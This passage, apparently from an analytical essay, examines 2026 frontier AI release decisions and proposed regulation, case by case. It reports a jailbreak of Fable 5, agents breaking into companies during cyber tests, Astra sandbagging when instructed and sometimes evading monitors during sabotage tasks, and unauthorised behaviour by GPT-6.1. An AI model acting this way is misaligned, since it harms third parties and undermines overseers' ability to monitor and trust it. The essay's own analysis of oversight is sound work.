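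The government could block a release, and even internal training or use, if the risk to the public was "unacceptable", subject to a defined administrative process. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that it could also block a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. The regulator would then decide whether a risk is acceptable, which is the largest change from current law. But the outline doesn't define an unacceptable risk, so an official with one estimate of 2 incidents and another of 40 would still need a rule for deciding whether to block the model.

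Amodei is willing to accept a veto and argues that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts a critic's complaint that an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a system. The November essay instead treats federal law mainly as a minimum that states may exceed. Anthropic voluntarily plans to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, which is shorter than the legal minimum of 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests.

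Some critics want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would avoid conflicting estimates for the systems it covered, but someone would still have to decide which systems to ban. Neither approach is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected President Trump to veto any regulation they passed.

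A future law could divide the decision between developers and regulators according to what each does well. The developer knows its system best, so it should build the harm models, propose the stages and withdraw access at once when something goes wrong. The regulator should set the acceptable harm rate and the decision rule, and confirm the results before access widens. If either side can stop a release but both must agree to widen it, the developer can't expose other people to more risk on its own, but an overly cautious regulator can delay wider access indefinitely. The law should therefore give the regulator a deadline for each reversible stage and require it to publish an estimate of the benefit lost whenever it refuses.

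## How release decisions of 2026 were made

Amodei's proposals would give the US government formal power to block releases, but officials and developers were already restricting, delaying or withdrawing leading models in 2026. In the six cases below, they did so while the likely harm was uncertain. The useful questions for each case are which estimates conflicted, which options were open, what the decision-maker chose, what would have justified wider access, and what happened next. As far as the public record shows, no decision-maker named any of the decision rules compared earlier, so matching a choice to a rule is an interpretation, and most of the choices fit more than one rule.

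### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but gave them only to its cyber-defence partners until June. That month, it released one underlying model in two forms. The public version, Fable 5, had filters against dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed.

Critics first objected that Fable 5 was too restricted. According to its documentation, some requests about advanced AI development would go to a less capable model without notifying users. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, told his followers that an easier way to slow AI's self-improvement was for the leading company to stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Fortune (2026) reports that the critics soon got at least part of what they wanted. They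 had a good case against the secrecy, because users who don't know about a restriction can't report the problems it causes them.

On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's filters. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the discovery to researchers reportedly at Amazon. Citing only anonymous sources, it also mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would use the jailbreak.

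The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak added to an attacker's abilities. According to Anthropic, it amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Comparing Fable with those models was the right kind of test, because it addressed marginal risk. But the evidence came from the company that wanted access restored, and a method that finds easy flaws in one demonstration might find harder ones elsewhere.

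Anthropic also pointed to thousands of hours of testing in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually, but argued that monitoring and filters kept Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. That argument is the closest thing to a stated rule in the episode, although a standard based on marginal risk doesn't limit total risk.

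Officials had milder options in principle, such as asking Anthropic to block certain coding requests while it investigated, but the order's wording made a partial suspension impossible. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic had shown that it could end access quickly, but not that it could do so for only one group of users.

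The suspension is compatible with maxmin if officials counted only the harm from leaving the model online. It is also compatible with expected utility if they gave serious misuse enough weight, perhaps because of unpublished evidence. In the running example, taking a fully released system offline for 18 days loses about 1.6 units if L is true and avoids a loss of about 5.9 units if H is true. If investigators can study the jailbreak while the system stays online, the suspension is worthwhile only when the weight on H is above the usual threshold of 21%.

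Since the letter gave no details, Anthropic did not know what would end the suspension. Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence.

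Officials therefore restored the less restricted model first, to a few defenders, which makes sense if the choice of users matters more than the filters. Restoring Fable 5 to the public is harder to reconcile with maxmin, unless officials had ruled out serious misuse or had started to count the harm from withholding it. According to The Next Web, several outlets attributed the decision to industry criticism and foreign competition, but this was their analysis, not an official explanation. Anthropic capped Fable's usage at half the normal weekly limits until 7 July. This cap was not a gate, because it ended on a fixed date regardless of what happened before then.

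Anthropic argued that recalling models over any narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases. That standard would have this effect, but the government never said it was applying it. Anthropic's stronger objection was to the process. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a transparent legal procedure based on technical facts. This objection would hold even if officials were right about the jailbreak, because a developer can't produce evidence to answer a concern it doesn't know about. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

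### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 26 June it gave the model to about 20 vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities. OpenAI described the restriction as a temporary step towards broader availability "in the coming weeks", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

The clearest public conflict was between METR's own estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the model. They ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The government had broader concerns, from cyberattacks to military misuse. OpenAI could have released the model anyway, since compliance with the executive order was voluntary, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

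OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." His concern was reasonable because officials could favour some companies over others, and outsiders couldn't check whether they had, since OpenAI didn't disclose the partners' names. But developers can also show favouritism when they choose their own partners.

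OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day stage that was too short and had too few users to reveal much about misuse. In the running example, the partners cause 2% of the full harm. If H is true, they have an 89% chance of going 13 days without an incident, so seeing no incidents would lower the weight on H only from 30% to about 28%. The delay may still have been worthwhile if officials used it to run their own tests. It also gave defenders a short head start.

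The choice is as compatible with minimax regret as with a developer that would have preferred full release but wanted to avoid a dispute. The stated condition doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because "in the coming weeks" gives a time when access might widen but no result that would prevent it.

Later that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cyber evaluation. Vetting customers could not have prevented this, because the agents were working for OpenAI. A developer that limits outside access should therefore assess the harm from internal use separately.

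### GPT-6 Astra

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and slowed its release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, but Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in April seems more likely to have been the first.

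OpenAI then tried to settle the question with more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On that version, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra also built a chain of exploits that let a web page run commands on the computer displaying it. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded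 that Astra was Critical.

Testing was useful here because the dispute was about what the model could do, which affordable tests could settle. The tests took OpenAI less than a month. It was harder to determine whether the safeguards would work and whether Astra would behave in use as it did in tests. OpenAI's main evidence is a comparison of Astra with Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
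| Refuses requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacks off-limits systems planted as bait, with cyber safeguards off | 56% | 0% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
| Can control what it writes in its reasoning | Less | More |

In the first row, 8.5% of jailbreak requests were not refused, compared with 41% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, one person's attempts are not independent, and filters and monitoring might catch someone who keeps trying. Those two safeguards therefore matter a great deal, and the 8.5% can't be taken as the share of real attempts that succeed.

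OpenAI doesn't say in its post how many tests produced the zero in the second row. If it ran 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. A model might also behave well because it recognises the bait.

That possibility is harder to dismiss because Astra's reasoning is less revealing than Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to do badly on an evaluation, it did so undetected, and when they asked it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, describes this as an uncomfortable trade-off between better alignment and visibility into the model's reasoning.

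It also affects how to read the third row. The number of flags could have halved because the model misbehaved half as much, or because it misbehaved as much as before and the monitors missed more of it. The bait tests support the first explanation, since they record what the model tried to do. OpenAI also says that Astra evaded monitors mainly when testers instructed it to. Still, any gate based on counting incidents requires knowing the detection rate, and OpenAI was releasing a model that could lower that rate.

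On 3 September, OpenAI began a broad release of Astra but limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. It could instead have withheld Astra, given it only to vetted partners or released it with all its abilities. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first. It stated the order in which groups would get access, but not what results it would require before expanding access or what results would lead it to withdraw access.

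Astra's developer judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A developer using maxmin could release Astra only if it thought that, with the safeguards in place, release would not do more harm than good under any of the harm models it was considering. The decision fits better with expected utility and a low weight on serious harm, or with the smooth rule. Both can support giving ordinary functions to many people and dangerous ones to a few, if the restriction removes much more harm than benefit.

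OpenAI soon expanded the deployment to always-on agents as well. On 29 September, less than four weeks after the launch, it added an appendix to the system card on "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra, according to the card's revision history (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says they use existing capabilities. But running continuously gives the model more chances to cause harm, and a clean record with ordinary chat users would be little evidence of its safety in this use. OpenAI should therefore treat such a product as a new stage, with its own gate.

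### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which lists the year's incidents, says OpenAI needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model and praised it for staying within its authorised scope, so good results for one version are evidently weak evidence about the next.

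Users lost less when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 than they would have if it had withheld Astra, because they could keep using Astra and missed only the improvement. If the new version would add 2 units under L instead of 8 and still lose 30 under H, the break-even weight on H falls from 21% to about 6%. Under most of the rules, OpenAI would then withhold the new version at some weights that would have justified releasing the first model. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 is compatible with maxmin, expected utility and the all-or-nothing version of minimax regret, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's attitude to ambiguity. OpenAI could also have released the model to a small group, but vetting users reduces the risk of misuse more than the risk that the model exceeds its instructions.

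Two days later, Google restricted its own strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon. The AFP report *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) says that Google would withhold the model from the public "for now". That phrase gives no measure of harm and no condition for wider release. The restriction came 12 days after Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a cyber test in May. KTVU reports that Google disclosed this after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. The timing alone doesn't show that the incident made Google more cautious, though it may have.

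Minimax regret and the smooth rule could each lead to a restricted release of Argon, and so could expected utility if Google thinks its first users are much safer than the public. Outsiders can't narrow down the possible rules without knowing how Google chose those users or what it hopes to learn from them.

### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He also disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and limited its staff's use of one of them. Some coverage treated these decisions as one. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports a six-week delay to a model's release. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by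 six weeks* correctly separates them.

Anthropic has different conditions for releasing models and for training them. It will resume general releases when its misuse classifiers reach a higher standard. It will start pretraining in January if it is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment, and smaller experiments continue in the meantime. A model that doesn't exist yet can't harm the public, so the training delay mainly gives Anthropic time to prepare for the next release decision.

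Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company hadn't confirmed them and that some experts thought them overblown. Amodei did not publish conflicting harm estimates. He said only that the misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models.

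During the delay, Anthropic was moving over 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing environments to protect its model weights. Option value can justify this kind of delay, since the company should be better able to release safely afterwards.

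Anthropic kept its existing models available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). That fits Bewley's rule, which favours the status quo. But expected utility could lead to the same choice, because the new models are more capable and so could do more harm with the same filters. Maxmin is a poor fit, since Amodei rejects stopping development altogether, arguing that it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

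The objections were mostly about whether the delay was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the staff transfers were costly, and a third said that an employee would expose a fake pause. The doubt is reasonable because outsiders can't see Anthropic's earlier schedule. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic perhaps could, and they would be the right people to confirm that the schedule had changed.

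Evidence on how much the delay hurts Anthropic is mixed. METR had estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, six weeks of lost work equals about twelve weeks at the earlier pace. Yet the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to the Associated Press text in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do serious damage, although a single day's price can move for many reasons.

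It is also unclear how much protection the pause on releases provides. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Amodei didn't name the launches he had postponed. Rivals may also catch up. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, about six months after Mythos Preview first reached defenders.

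By early December, Anthropic had not announced an end to either delay. The company has said it may extend the training delay, but it hasn't published the standard it will apply at the January review.

### The cases side by side

The last column is an interpretation in every row.

| Case | Main uncertainty | Choice | Stated condition for widening | What happened next | Compatible rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
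| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | How much a jailbreak added to attackers' abilities | The government ordered a suspension for foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off everyone | None in the order, as Anthropic describes it | Access returned on 1 July after Anthropic made three commitments | Maxmin, or expected utility with a high weight on misuse |
| GPT-5.6 | How capable and dangerous it was | About 20 vetted partners first | "In the coming weeks" | Public release after 13 days | Minimax regret, or deference to the government |
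| GPT-6 Astra | First its cyber capability, then whether safeguards would hold | Broad release with advanced cyber work restricted | Testers first, then Daybreak Blue, with no threshold | OpenAI added always-on agents within four weeks | Expected utility with a low weight on harm, or the smooth rule |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether it would exceed its authority | OpenAI halted the rollout | A better balance between capability and unauthorised behaviour | No later release reported | Most rules, since the older model remained available |
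| Gemini 4 Argon | Unspecified safety concerns | Restricted release | "For now" | Still restricted at the last report, on 30 September | Minimax regret, the smooth rule, or expected utility with safer first users |
| Anthropic's new models | Whether filters, security and alignment were good enough | No general release for now, and pretraining at least six weeks later | Better misuse classifiers for release, satisfactory progress for training | Both delays continued into December | Expected utility, or Bewley's rule |

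### Steps missing from the public record

The release decisions most often omitted a measurable threshold for changing access. The companies and officials gave dates, sequences or general standards, such as better classifiers, but no count or rate at which they would widen or withdraw access. Secrecy can be justified while a stage is running, but the first stage of GPT-5.6 ended in July, so OpenAI could now publish what it was looking for in those 13 days and what it found.

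OpenAI's posts on Astra contain refusal rates and capability scores, and Anthropic's statement on Fable contains hours of testing, but neither company publishes an estimate of how many harmful incidents to expect. The companies may have such estimates and consider them too uncertain to publish. If so, publishing a range would still help, especially for a regulator trying to work out whether the disagreement is about capability, attackers or safeguards.

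Calculating a break-even weight requires a harm rate and an estimate of the benefit lost to restrictions, and the benefit estimate is usually missing too. Anthropic and OpenAI both complained that restrictions kept useful tools from people, but neither quantified the lost benefit in the Fable or GPT-5.6 dispute. The government didn't publish an estimate either, although its order cut off a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

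Detection rates deserve more attention than they get. OpenAI disclosed that Astra could evade its monitors under some conditions, but not what share of real misuse it expects to catch. Anthropic's case for Fable also relied on detecting jailbreaks quickly, but its statement included no detection rate, so outsiders couldn't have told whether a low incident count meant little misuse or poor detection.
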